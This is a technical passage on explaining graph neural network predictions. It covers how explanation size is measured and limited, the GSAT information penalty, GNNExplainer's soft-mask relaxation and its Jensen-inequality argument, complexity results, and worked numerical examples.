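Factual explanations have the same problem in symmetric graphs. If swapping the two nitro groups in the molecule leaves the graph unchanged, each group is a smallest sufficient subgraph. *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves that no explainer can then return a single subgraph that is minimal and also treat the two groups alike. Returning one group breaks the symmetry, and returning both as one subgraph is not minimal. An explainer can keep explanations minimal and treat the groups alike only if it doesn't have to return a single subgraph. It could, for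 example, return the whole set of tied explanations.

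## How size is measured and limited

The general objective does not specify what $|G_S|$ counts. Methods usually count edges, but some count nodes or features, or measure the share of the graph that remains. Which of two subgraphs is smaller can depend on the measure used. If edges can be partly present, continuous measures must replace these counts. Some methods limit information instead of size.

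### Counting nodes, edges and features

With a hard mask, the number of edges is the sum of the mask:

$$|E_S| = \sum_{e \in E} m_e$$

where $E$ is the set of edges in the input graph and $m_e$ is the mask value of edge $e$. The number of nodes, $|V_S|$, usually comes with the rule that an edge stays whenever both of its end nodes do.

Suppose a graph consists of a house (the five-node motif from BA-Shapes) and a chain of five edges that starts at one of the house's corners. The graph has 10 nodes and 11 edges.

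| Subgraph | Nodes | Edges | Share of nodes | Share of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 5 | 6 | 50% | 55% |
| Chain | 6 | 5 | 60% | 45% |

Limiting the number of nodes favours dense patterns, while limiting the number of edges favours chains and stars. For example, a house has five nodes and six edges, and a six-node chain has five edges. If the model made the same prediction on either one alone, a budget of five nodes would return the house and a budget of five edges would return the chain. A connected subgraph with $n$ nodes has between $n-1$ and $n(n-1)/2$ edges, so one with ten nodes can have from 9 to 45. Selecting by nodes is also coarser, because it keeps every edge between the selected nodes. It can't select the five-node cycle in a house without the edge that crosses it.

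Edge counts depend on how the software stores bonds. If it stores each bond once in each direction, as Luo and colleagues did for MUTAG, a budget of ten edges covers only five bonds. Deleting edges also leaves the nodes in place. In graph classification, the readout still includes every atom, so a model that only detects nitrogen atoms would give the same prediction with no bonds, and its explanation would have size 0. Chen, Amara and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network*, object more generally that size ignores the information in node and edge features.

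The size of an explanation can also be measured by counting features. GNNExplainer can learn a second mask, $F$, over the columns of the feature matrix, and limit $\sum_j F_j$, the number of columns that stay. For a molecule, the result shows which properties of the atoms matter as well as which bonds. The feature budget is separate from the edge budget, so there is no need to decide how many features an edge is worth. But a feature count depends heavily on the encoding. Chen and colleagues list 14 features per atom for MUTAG, which encode the type of atom, and a single column of atomic numbers could hold the same information.

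A limit on the share of the graph's edges in the subgraph has the form $|E_S| \le k\,|E|$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. Papers often report this share as "sparsity", but they define the term differently. Yuan and colleagues use it for the share removed, so a higher value means a smaller subgraph. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the average edge score, so a smaller subgraph has a lower value.

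Chen and colleagues also list a "soft size constraint", the distance between the adjacency matrices of $G$ and $G_S$. This suits counterfactuals, which should stay close to the input. Penalizing this distance in a factual explanation would favor keeping the whole graph, which makes the distance zero.

### Connectedness

None of these counts depends on whether the remaining edges touch each other. In addition to the size limit, some methods require the subgraph to be connected, meaning that a path inside it joins every pair of its nodes.

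For node classification, the smallest subgraph with a given loss is connected even if connectedness isn't required, because removing a piece that has no path to the target node makes the subgraph smaller and leaves the loss unchanged. Requiring connectedness mainly keeps a search from considering useless candidates.

In graph classification, requiring the explanation to be connected can rule out the correct one. Suppose a model predicts "mutagenic" only when it finds two nitro groups, and eight bonds separate the two nitrogen atoms. The four nitrogen–oxygen bonds are enough to preserve the prediction, but a connected explanation needs twelve bonds because it must also include the eight that link the groups. With a limit of ten bonds, no connected explanation would preserve the prediction. Requiring connectedness suits tasks where one compact motif determines the label, such as BA-2Motifs.

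A method can guarantee connectedness by starting from one node and repeatedly adding a neighbouring edge until it reaches the budget. Chen and colleagues describe several explainers that learn which edge to add next. PGExplainer offers a softer option, a penalty on adjacent edges with different mask values. For two edges that share a node, with values $m$ and $m'$, it is the cross-entropy

$$-\big[m \log m' + (1-m)\log(1-m')\big]$$

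The penalty is 0.325 if both values are 0.9, and 2.083 if one is 0.9 and the other 0.1. It encourages clusters but doesn't guarantee a single one, because two separate groups of edges raise the penalty only at their borders.

### Sums, expected counts and entropy

When mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the number of edges kept has no obvious meaning. Three quantities replace it, often in combination.

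The simplest measure of size is the sum of the mask values, $\sum_e m_e$, also called the L1 penalty because it is the L1 norm of the mask. It is easy to minimise, since lowering any value by 0.1 lowers the penalty by 0.1. SMGNN, one of the self-explainable models that Tai and colleagues tested, divides the sum by the number of edges in the graph, so that size is measured as a share of the graph's edges.

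The L0 penalty is the number of mask entries that aren't exactly zero. It is the closest to what a reader would count, but it has no useful gradient, because lowering a value from 0.9 to 0.1 leaves it unchanged. The usual solution is to make the mask random and minimise the expected count, $\sum_e \pi_e$, which changes smoothly with the probability $\pi_e$ that edge $e$ has a non-zero value. GraphMask uses this expected count and trains by drawing random masks.

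The entropy term measures how undecided the mask is:

$$-\sum_e \big[m_e \log m_e + (1-m_e)\log(1-m_e)\big]$$

It is largest when every value is 0.5 and zero when every value is 0 or 1. Here are all three for some masks over four edges:

| Mask | Sum (L1) | Non-zero entries (L0) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2.773 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 1.300 |
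| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The sum of the mask weights is the same for a mask that keeps two edges and drops the rest as for one that gives every edge a weight of one half. The L0 count differs between these two masks but is the same for the last three masks. Entropy does not measure size, since it is zero both for the two-edge mask and for the whole graph.

GNNExplainer adds the sum and the entropy together. Their combined effect on an edge that makes no difference to the loss depends on where its value starts. The sum always pushes the value down, while the entropy pushes it towards whichever end is nearer. With weights $\lambda_1$ on the sum and $\lambda_2$ on the entropy, the two pushes cancel at

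$$m = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda_1/\lambda_2}}$$

If the weights are equal, the threshold is 0.731. A useless edge whose mask value starts below 0.731 falls towards 0, but one that starts above it rises towards 1 and ends up in the explanation. A heavier weight on the sum moves the threshold closer to 1, so the explanation includes fewer useless edges.

### Limiting information instead of size

The *graph information bottleneck* (GIB) limits how much the subgraph reveals about the input graph. *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) describes its objective as a prediction term and a compression term. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, write the constrained version next to the ordinary size limit:

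$$\max_{G_S \subseteq G} I(G_S; Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |G_S| \le K \;\;\text{or}\;\; I(G_S; G) \le \gamma$$

where $I$ is mutual information, and $K$ and $\gamma$ are the two possible limits.

A larger explanation can carry less information than a smaller one. Suppose eight equally likely molecules all contain the same benzene ring. An explainer that always returns the ring produces six-bond explanations that carry 0 bits, because they are the same for every molecule. If the explainer instead returns a single bond of a kind unique to each molecule, its explanations carry 3 bits, which is enough to identify the molecule.

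Chen and colleagues consider the information limit more fundamental than a size limit and more flexible across graphs of different sizes. It also accounts for node features, which an edge count misses. But it doesn't limit how much a person has to look at, as the benzene ring shows, and it doesn't prevent the empty codes that Huang and colleagues warned about. If half the molecules are mutagenic, a code with one kind of bond for each class carries only 1 bit, the minimum needed to reveal the label. In a self-explainable GNN, the part that predicts can learn to predict the label from such a code because it trains together with the part that selects.

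There is also a practical obstacle. Computing $I(G_S; G)$ requires the overall distribution of explanations, $p(G_S)$, across all input graphs, and this is intractable. One option is an expensive estimate. Another is to replace $p(G_S)$ by a fixed distribution $q(G_S)$, called a prior, which gives an upper bound:

$$I(G_S; G) = \mathbb{E}_G\big[D_{KL}\big(p(G_S \mid G)\,\|\,q(G_S)\big)\big] - D_{KL}\big(p(G_S)\,\|\,q(G_S)\big) \le \mathbb{E}_G\big[D_{KL}\big(p(G_S \mid G)\,\|\,q(G_S)\big)\big]$$

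The inequality holds because a KL divergence is never negative. Pushing the right-hand side down therefore also limits the information.

### The term in GSAT

GSAT, a self-explainable GNN that Miao, Liu and Li introduced in 2022, uses this bound. It gives each edge a probability $p$ of staying, and draws edges independently, so the divergence splits into one term per edge. With a prior probability $r$ for every edge, the term is

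$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,r) = p\log\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

For $r = 0.7$, it has these values:

| $p$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1.204 | 0.794 | 0.087 | 0 | 0.116 | 0.357 |

The penalty for each edge is lowest at $p = 0.7$ and is more than three times as large at $p = 0$, where the edge is removed, as at $p = 1$, where it is kept. Minimizing this term alone therefore does not produce a small subgraph. In a graph with ten edges, a two-edge explanation, with two probabilities at 1 and eight at 0, would have a total penalty of 10.345, compared with 3.567 for keeping the entire graph.

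Random sampling makes important edges stand out. With a prior of $r = 0.7$, an edge left at that probability is missing from 30% of the draws, so a prediction that depends on it often fails. The prediction loss pushes the probability of such an edge towards 1, where the penalty is 0.357, while edges that don't matter can stay at 0.7 without penalty. The explanation is therefore a ranking of edges, and someone who wants a subgraph still has to choose a cutoff. A lower prior does favour small subgraphs. With $r = 0.1$, the penalty is 2.303 for keeping an edge for certain and 0.105 for removing it.

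In Tai and colleagues' experiments, GSAT's average edge score was 74% on BA-2Motifs and between 44% and 64% on three sets of molecules. On one of these, Mutagenicity, SMGNN averaged 20% with its direct penalty on size, compared with GSAT's 44%. GSAT still separated the annotated edges from the rest slightly better, with an AUC of 0.990 against 0.981. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether a mask is small.

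### Redundant edges and disagreement between training runs

A limit that is too loose can make explanations inconsistent as well as long. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, examined why self-explainable models that differ only in their random seed give different explanations. They attributed this to redundancy, meaning unnecessary edges that remain because the limit on size or information is too weak. Their code trains each model ten times, on BA-2Motifs and three molecular datasets, with GIN and GCN versions. It compares explanations by their structural Hamming distance (the number of edges on which two explanations differ) and by AUC.

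When the size budget allows more edges than the prediction needs, explanations can vary between training runs. Suppose a graph has ten edges and the prediction needs two of them. If the explanation may contain only two edges, only one explanation works, and every run should find it. If it may contain four, each run can also include any two of the other eight edges, which gives 28 possible explanations. If those extra edges are chosen at random, an average of three edges will appear in one run's explanation but not in another's, even though both include the two that matter. *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, by Tai, Zhong and colleagues, similarly describes explainers as giving importance to irrelevant features when the budget allows it.

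The 2026 paper by Tai and colleagues reuses the ten trained versions of nearly every model, and its figures only partly fit this account. On Mutagenicity, a graph attention network with no size penalty had an average edge score of 89%, and its AUC varied by 6.0 percentage points around a mean of 91.7. The AUC of SMGNN, which has a size penalty, varied by only 0.4 points around a mean of 98.1. But on Benzene, a set of molecules in which the benzene ring is the correct explanation, SMGNN's AUC varied by 2.7 points and the attention network's by 2.2, so the size penalty did not make the results steadier there. This test is indirect, since two runs can have the same AUC and still select different edges.

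According to the 2026 paper, the earlier work gave two reasons why size limits end up too weak. One is that graphs differ, so a single penalty can't suit them all. The other is that researchers choose the penalty's strength by accuracy on held-out data, which surplus edges barely affect. For SMGNN on BA-2Motifs, accuracy stayed at about 95–97% across the weaker penalties, then fell to 93% at a strength of 0.5 and 81% at 1. Anyone choosing by accuracy would avoid the strong penalties and have little reason to prefer one weak penalty over another.

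Redundancy is hard to eliminate, so the remedy in the 2025 paper is to combine the explanations of several separately trained models, known as an ensemble. In the ten-edge example, the two necessary edges appear in every model's explanation and each of the others appears in a quarter of them, so averaging over many models gives the necessary edges a score of 1 and the others about 0.25. With five models, the chance that a particular unnecessary edge appears in all of the explanations is about one in a thousand. Training five models takes about five times as much computation as training one.

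Averaging works because the surplus edges vary randomly between models. An unnecessary edge that every model selects remains in the average. If either of two nitro groups is enough for the prediction and each model selects one, both groups average about 0.5 and look only moderately important. A self-explainable GNN is supposed to provide the subgraph from which it made its prediction, and the average isn't that subgraph for any single model.

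Another method needs only one model and less computation. Tai and colleagues (2026) run the model again on its own explanation and lower each edge's score in proportion to how much that score changes between the two runs. This adds 4–6% to the computing time. It raised the AUC in all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets, by up to 3.9 points. The average edge score also fell, for instance from 89% to 74% for the attention network on Mutagenicity, but the method can only lower scores. Cai and colleagues repeat the selection several times and multiply the scores, so an edge must score highly in every round. On artificial graphs with misleading correlations between base graph and label, this raised the AUC of a GIN-based GSAT from 72.0 to 80.5 in the hardest setting.

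### Choosing a budget

On artificial graphs, the planted motif's size is a natural limit for the explanation, and Ying and colleagues used it. This gives the explainer part of the answer, which is unknown for real data. On their real datasets, they set the limit to ten. Others base the limit on what a person can understand. Chen and colleagues, for example, averaged their faithfulness scores over explanations with fewer than 20 edges.

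Without such a starting point, one can compute the lowest loss at several sizes and look for the point where adding edges barely reduces it further. In the four-edge example, the second edge removes most of the loss and the third makes almost no difference, so two edges is a sensible limit. On larger graphs, the curve of loss against size depends on how good the search is at each size, and it may have no clear bend.

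The right size can also differ from graph to graph. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the graphs average 52 edges in one set of molecules and 541 in a set made from images of handwritten digits. A limit of 20 edges is 38% of the average graph in the first set and 4% in the second. If the evidence grows with the graph, this limit is much stricter for the digit graphs than for the molecules.

When the evidence doesn't grow with the molecule, a fixed share causes the opposite problem. A nitro group and the bond that attaches it make up three bonds in a molecule of any size. A 10% limit allows one bond in a molecule with ten, which is too few for the group, and ten bonds in a molecule with a hundred, which is seven more than it needs. A penalty on the share has a similar effect. With a strength of 1, SMGNN's penalty is 0.1 per edge in the small molecule and 0.01 in the large one, so an edge that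 lowers the loss by 0.05 would stay in the large molecule but be removed from the small one.

Both kinds of limit allow the same number of edges for two molecules with the same number of bonds, even if one molecule's prediction depends on two toxic groups and the other's on only one. Setting a tolerance on the loss instead lets each graph keep as many edges as its prediction requires. EiG-Search also chooses the size separately for each graph.

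## Relaxed masks and gradient descent

Trying every subgraph works only when the graph is small. A graph with 30 edges has about 1.07 billion subgraphs, and a model that takes a millisecond on each would need twelve days to process them all. A size limit helps. Only 593,775 of these subgraphs have exactly six edges, and the model can process those in ten minutes. But there are 17 trillion ways to choose ten edges out of a hundred, and processing those would take about 550 years.

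GNNExplainer avoids enumerating subgraphs by giving each edge a weight between 0 and 1, rather than either keeping or removing it. Gradient descent can then adjust all the weights at once.

### Why simpler searches can fail

A search could skip most subgraphs if the loss followed a simple pattern. For example, if each edge lowered the loss by its own fixed amount, one could sort the edges by that amount and keep the top few. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study weaker patterns that also make a search easier. Under monotonicity, adding a feature to an explanation never makes it worse. Under submodularity, a feature's contribution never grows as the explanation gets larger, and under supermodularity it never shrinks. They show that explanations of a single prediction need not follow any of these patterns.

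The four-edge example, with logit $z = -2 + 5ab + c$, breaks two of them. Adding $b$ to the empty graph leaves the loss unchanged, but adding it to $\{a\}$ lowers the loss by 2.078, so its contribution grows. Adding $c$ to the empty graph lowers the loss by 0.814, but adding it to $\{a, b\}$ lowers the loss by only 0.030, so its contribution shrinks. *Scalable Explanation of Inferences on Large Graphs* (2019) gives a three-node example of a growing contribution for belief propagation, an older method that also passes messages along edges. Monotonicity fails if any edge counts against the prediction, as edge $e$ did in the five-edge version.

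Without monotonicity, a search that deletes edges one at a time can stop before it finds the smallest explanation. Suppose two neighbours of the target node send it the values +1 and −1, and the model predicts "yes" whenever the values the node receives add up to zero. The prediction on the whole graph is "yes". Deleting either edge changes it to "no", so the search stops with both edges in the explanation. But deleting both gives "yes" again, so the smallest subgraph that preserves the prediction is the empty one.

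Bassan and colleagues find that monotonicity is always restored if one averages over many inputs to ask which features matter to the model in general. Deleting features one at a time is then guaranteed to end at a set with no superfluous part. These averaged results do little to explain a single prediction, such as why the model classified a particular molecule as a mutagen.

### What is known about the problem's hardness

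Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP, a large family that includes many problems with no known efficient algorithm.

*Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) proves that checking a candidate subgraph, by running the GNN on it and looking at the answer, takes polynomial time for a fixed GNN. Finding the smallest candidate is harder. Bassan and colleagues prove that for neural networks in general, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find the smallest set of features that preserves a prediction, or even guarantee a set within a bounded factor of the smallest size. The result holds when the features outside the set take their values from a single reference input,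 such as all zeros. Setting a feature to zero is the counterpart of deleting an edge.

To prove that even a set with no superfluous part is hard to find, they start from the satisfiability problem, which asks whether any assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. The idea carries over to graphs. If the target node has $n$ neighbours, each with a feature that no other neighbour has, the sum of the incoming messages determines exactly which edges are present. The small neural network inside a GIN layer can compute any formula from that sum, so it can be built to answer "yes" if all the edges are present or if the formula is true. Any smaller subgraph that preserves the "yes" then gives an assignment that makes the formula true, so finding one is as hard as solving the formula.

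That construction builds a new GNN for every formula. The hardness proofs for GNNs with fixed weights concern neighbouring problems:

- *View-based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* selects subgraphs for a whole class of graphs, together with patterns that summarise them. It proves that this is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, a class that most researchers believe is harder than NP, and that it remains NP-hard when the graphs have no edges at all.
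- *SliceGX* (2025) proves that its own version is NP-hard by a reduction from maximum coverage, the problem of choosing a few sets that together contain as many elements as possible. Its objective rewards a subgraph for its influence in the network, which is not the performance loss.

Results about "sufficient reasons" usually don't settle the matter, because they concern a stricter requirement. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, study the problem of finding the smallest set of features that fixes the prediction whatever values the other features take. They find that it is solvable in polynomial time for a perceptron (a single weighted sum with a cutoff), NP-complete for decision trees, and $\Sigma_2^P$-complete for multilayer networks. For multilayer networks, even checking a candidate set is intractable, because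 the other features can take so many combinations of values. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) makes the same point about GNNs, where checking such an explanation involves the model's output on all possible subgraphs.

*On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) calls the weaker requirement *deletion sufficiency*: the prediction must stay the same when everything outside the explanation is deleted. Some subgraph always meets it, since the whole graph does. The strict version for graphs requires the same prediction on every graph that contains the explanation, and there may be no such explanation. In MUTAG, they found that 14% of the molecules are contained in another molecule with the opposite label. If a model predicts both labels correctly, no part of the smaller molecule can guarantee its label.

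These are all worst-case results. They rule out an efficient method that always works, but a GNN trained on molecules may well be easier to explain than one built to encode a logic puzzle.

### Edges that are partly present

Gradient descent needs to know how the loss responds to a small change, and a hard mask has no small changes. An edge is in or out, and the loss jumps from one value to another. The relaxation replaces the hard mask by a soft mask, with a value $m_e$ anywhere between 0 and 1 for each edge, and minimises

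$$L\big(Y; f(G_m)\big) + \lambda \sum_e m_e$$

where $G_m$ is the input graph with edge $e$ scaled by $m_e$. A GNN can run on $G_m$ because its adjacency matrix may hold fractions. In the simplest kind of layer, an edge with a mask value of 0.3 delivers 30% of its message.

In the four-edge example, the formula for the logit can also be used with fractional masks. If all four masks are 0.5, the path contributes $5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.25$ and edge $c$ contributes 0.5, so $z = -0.25$ and the probability of "yes" is 0.438. Raising the mask on $a$ slightly lowers the loss, because the mask on $b$ is above zero. With hard masks, adding $a$ made no difference unless $b$ was in the explanation, which is why the greedy search missed the pair.

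### GNNExplainer as an algorithm

Ying and colleagues store one adjustable parameter $\theta_e$ for each edge and convert it to a mask value with the sigmoid function, $m_e = 1/(1+e^{-\theta_e})$. Since the sigmoid always lies between 0 and 1, the parameters can take any value. Spinelli, Scardapane and Uncini (2021), in *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, restate the method compactly, with random starting values. Step by step, it runs as follows:

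1. Cut out the computation graph of the prediction and give each of its edges a random $\theta_e$.
2. Apply the sigmoid to get the soft mask.
3. Multiply the adjacency matrix by the mask, entry by entry.
4. Run the trained GNN on the result, with its weights frozen, and read off the probability of the label to be explained.
5. Add up the loss, $-\log P(y \mid G_m)$, the size penalty and the entropy term.
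6. Compute the gradient of this total with respect to every $\theta_e$ and take a step downhill.
7. Repeat from step 2 a few hundred times.
8. Remove the edges with low mask values. The rest is the explanation.

Bahi, in the survey from 2026, still gives essentially this loop as the algorithm for explaining a GNN.

Ying and colleagues originally used 100 to 300 repetitions. In all their experiments, they gave the size penalty a weight of 0.005 and gave a weight of 0.5 to another term, which used the graph Laplacian, a matrix that measures how much values differ between neighbouring nodes. At 0.005 per edge, ten full edges add only 0.05 to the total, so the penalty removes edges that make almost no difference and leaves most of the selection to the final cutoff.

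The reported learning rate of 0.001 makes the cutoff even more important. The optimiser was Adam, a variant of gradient descent that typically moves each parameter by at most about the learning rate per step. In 300 steps, $\theta_e$ can therefore move by about 0.3, which takes a mask value from 0.50 to 0.57 at most. With those settings, the mask values would rank the edges but remain far from 0 and 1. If the random starting values differed by more than about 0.3, they would also affect the ranking.

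### Masking features

The mask over node features works in much the same way, but multiplying a feature by zero is a poor test of its importance if the feature was already close to zero. Suppose one column holds the electric charge of each atom and the model relies on a certain atom being neutral. That atom's charge is already 0, so masking it doesn't change the prediction, and the column looks irrelevant.

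Ying and colleagues therefore replace a masked feature by a value drawn from the data. If $X_S$ holds the original features, $Z$ a random draw from their observed distribution, and $F$ the feature mask, the model receives

$$X = Z + (X_S - Z) \odot F$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A mask value of 1 gives the original feature, 0 gives the random one, and 0.5 gives the midpoint. If the atom's charge now comes out as +1 in some draws and the prediction changes, the gradient will push the mask value for that column up. They limited the explanation to five features on every dataset.

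### Turning the mask into a subgraph

GNNExplainer still has to turn the soft mask into a subgraph, and this step departs from its stated objective. The objective sets a maximum size, $K_M$, which Ying and colleagues define first as a number of nodes and, one sentence later, as a number of edges. In the experiments, they treated $K_M$ as a minimum instead, searching for the highest cutoff at which the explanation had *at least* that size.

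This is because, after applying the cutoff, they kept only the connected piece containing the target node for node classification, and the largest connected piece for graph classification. If the ten highest-ranked edges are scattered over the graph, the connected piece may contain only three of them, and the cutoff has to be lowered until the piece is large enough. Some of the edges this adds may have low mask values and serve mainly to connect other edges.

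The procedure selects edges with equal mask values together. In the four-edge example, if $a$ and $b$ start with the same value, they stay equal throughout gradient descent because the formula treats them alike. If they rank highest, the procedure returns both, even when asked for one edge. Under a strict budget of one edge, the correct answer is $\{c\}$.

Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) used the same search for a cutoff in *Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability*. They required at least 15 nodes on real data so that structures such as fused carbon rings would fit.

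### The cost of an explanation

Each repetition takes one forward pass through the GNN and one backward pass to compute the gradient. *Parallelizing Node-Level Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives the running time of one such update as $O(mF)$ for a graph with $m$ edges and $F$ features per node, treating the number of layers as a constant. With 300 updates, explaining one prediction on the 30-edge graph takes 300 forward and 300 backward passes, whereas trying every six-edge subgraph takes 593,775 forward passes. The number of passes doesn't rise with the budget, since one ranking can supply subgraphs of any size.

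Each run is small because it is limited to a computation graph. Ying and colleagues report that their computation graphs had fewer than 100 nodes. But nothing carries over from one prediction to the next, so each node needs its own run. Explaining all 700 nodes of BA-Shapes with 300 updates each takes 210,000 updates.

### From random subgraphs to the average mask

The soft mask is convenient, and Ying and colleagues also justify it by interpreting each mask value as the probability that the corresponding edge is present.

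The first step in the argument is to look for the probability distribution over subgraphs that gives the lowest average loss, instead of the single subgraph with the lowest loss. The minimum loss stays the same, because an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it, and a distribution that always returns the best subgraph attains that value.

A distribution over all subgraphs of a 30-edge graph would need about a billion probabilities. The next step cuts this to 30 by assuming that each edge is present or absent independently of the others, with probability $m_e$. Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *A Model-Agnostic Graph Neural Network for Integrating Local and Global Information*, make the same assumption and point out that it turns the subgraph into a Gilbert random graph, a standard model in which every edge has its own coin toss. The probability of a hard mask $x$ is then

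$$P(x) = \prod_e m_e^{x_e}(1-m_e)^{1-x_e}$$

Independence rules out some distributions, such as "both $a$ and $b$ or neither", but it still allows one that always returns the best subgraph, with $m_e$ set to 1 for that subgraph's edges and 0 for the rest. The problem at this stage therefore has the same best answer as the original one.

The average over subgraphs is as hard to compute as before, so the last step replaces the average loss by the loss at the average mask:

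$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[L(Y; f(G_x))\big] \;\longrightarrow\; L\big(Y; f(G_m)\big)$$

The right-hand side needs only one run of the model, but it is a different quantity from the left-hand side. In the four-edge example, suppose $a$ and $b$ are each present with probability 0.5, while $c$ and $d$ are always absent. Both edges of the path are present a quarter of the time, with a loss of 0.049. Otherwise the loss is 2.127, so the average loss is 1.607. At the average mask, where $a$ and $b$ are 0.5, the logit is −0.75 and the loss is 1.137.

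Ying and colleagues justify the replacement by Jensen's inequality, a general fact about averages. They write that, if the loss is convex, it gives an upper bound. For a convex function, though, the inequality runs the other way:

$$L(\text{average mask}) \;\le\; \text{average of } L$$

The loss at the average mask (1.137 here) is a lower bound on the average loss (1.607). Reducing it doesn't guarantee a lower average loss, because the average can remain far above it. Reducing an upper bound would also push down the average loss, since the average can't exceed that bound.

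They add that neural networks aren't convex anyway, but that the method still tends to find good explanations in practice. The four-edge model isn't convex in its masks either. The mask with $a$ and $b$ both at 0.5 is halfway between the empty graph and $\{a, b\}$. Its loss is 1.137, which is higher than 1.088, the average of the losses at the two ends. The loss of a convex function at the halfway point would never exceed that average. So if a single coin toss decided whether to keep both edges or neither, the loss at the average mask would be higher than the average loss.

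With separate coin tosses, the lower bound does hold in this example. Each edge appears at most once in each term of the logit, so the average logit equals the logit at the average mask, and the bound follows because the loss is convex in the logit. In a GNN, an edge can easily appear more than once in a term. If a message crosses the same edge in two successive layers, the logit depends on the square of that edge's mask value. With $z = -2 + 5m^2$ and an average mask value of $m = 0.5$, the loss at the average mask is again 1.137, but the average loss is 1.088. In general, the loss at the average mask may therefore be lower or higher than the average loss.

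Lin and colleagues make the same substitution in a GNN that learns edge probabilities during training. They run the model once on the matrix of edge probabilities and call the result the model's expected output. In the four-edge example, this would give the exact expected logit but not the exact expected probability of "yes", which is 0.328, whereas the average mask gives 0.321.

The two quantities are equal when every mask value is 0 or 1, because nothing is random then. The entropy term pushes mask values towards 0 or 1, so it also narrows the gap between them. Zhou and colleagues instead keep the average and estimate it from random draws.

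### Gradient descent on the four-edge example

To follow the search in the example, suppose the size penalty is $\lambda = 0.3$ per edge, there is no entropy term, and every mask value starts at 0.5. Before the penalty is counted, raising $a$ or $b$ from this starting point lowers the loss at a rate of 1.41, raising $c$ lowers it at a rate of 0.56, and raising $d$ has no effect. The penalty increases the loss at a rate of 0.3 for each mask value, so $a$ and $b$ grow quickly, $c$ grows slowly and $d$ shrinks. The table shows plain gradient descent on the parameters $\theta_e$ with a step size of 4.

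| Steps | $a$ and $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | Probability of "yes" | Loss plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.438 | 1.426 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.800 | 0.971 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.892 | 0.816 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.903 | 0.739 |
| In the limit | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0.938 | 0.647 |

The mask value of edge $c$ rises in the first step and then falls. Raising it lowers the loss at a rate equal to the probability of "no", which exceeds the penalty of 0.3 only while the model gives "yes" a probability below 70%. Once $a$ and $b$ have raised the probability of "yes" above 70%, the penalty is larger and the mask value of $c$ shrinks toward zero.

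Any cutoff between 0 and 0.97 now returns $\{a, b\}$, the best subgraph for this penalty, with a total of 0.649. The soft mask's total is slightly lower because keeping the two edges just short of full strength reduces the penalty. Even this close to a hard mask, the substitution from the derivation still changes the loss. The loss is 0.064 at the final mask, but it would average 0.165 if the two values of 0.97 were probabilities, because at least one edge would be missing about 6% of the time.

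When every mask value starts at 0.05, the search ends at a different subgraph, $\{c\}$, with a total of 1.613. On this subgraph the model outputs "no". The benefit of raising $a$ is proportional to the mask value of $b$, and at the start it is only 0.22, less than the penalty of 0.3. The same holds for $b$, so both values shrink, which further reduces the benefit of raising either one. The benefit of raising $c$ doesn't depend on any other edge. Raising it lowers the loss at a rate of 0.87, so it grows until the edge is fully present.

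At $\{c\}$ no small change to the mask improves the total, so gradient descent stays at this local minimum, which is much worse than $\{a, b\}$. Starting at 0.1 instead of 0.05 would have avoided it, because the initial benefit of raising $a$ or $b$ would then be 0.43. Gradient descent can miss any explanation that depends on several edges acting together if those edges start with low mask values. Since GNNExplainer starts from random values, two runs on the same prediction can end at different subgraphs.

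The number of bad local minima depends on the GNN as well as the explainer, so Spinelli and colleagues change how the GNN is trained. At each training step, they pick a random node, run GNNExplainer on it for a few steps, adjust a copy of the GNN's weights to suit the resulting explanation, and train the GNN on its usual task from the adjusted weights. On two datasets where they tracked GNNExplainer's loss, it started and ended lower on GNNs trained this way, and the GNNs' accuracy didn't drop. The method doesn't help with a GNN that someone else has already trained.

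### The experiments of 2019

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on four artificial node-classification sets and two real sets of graphs. Three of the artificial sets, BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, are still used, as is the real set MUTAG. The fourth artificial set, BA-Community, joins two BA-Shapes graphs and gives the nodes random features that depend on their community, so a node's label depends on features as well as structure. The other real set, Reddit-Binary, has 2,000 discussion threads, in which nodes are users and edges are replies. The GNNs reached an accuracy of at least 95% on the node-classification sets and 85% on the graph-classification sets.

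The experiments compared GNNExplainer with two other methods, Grad and Att. Grad computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the adjacency matrix once, on the full graph, and takes it as the importance of each edge. Att trains a graph attention network and averages its attention weights over the layers. GNNExplainer's edge scores separated the planted motifs from the rest of the graph 17.1% more accurately on average than those of the other methods. The largest gain was 43.0%, on Tree-Grid, which the GNNExplainer paper describes as the hardest set.

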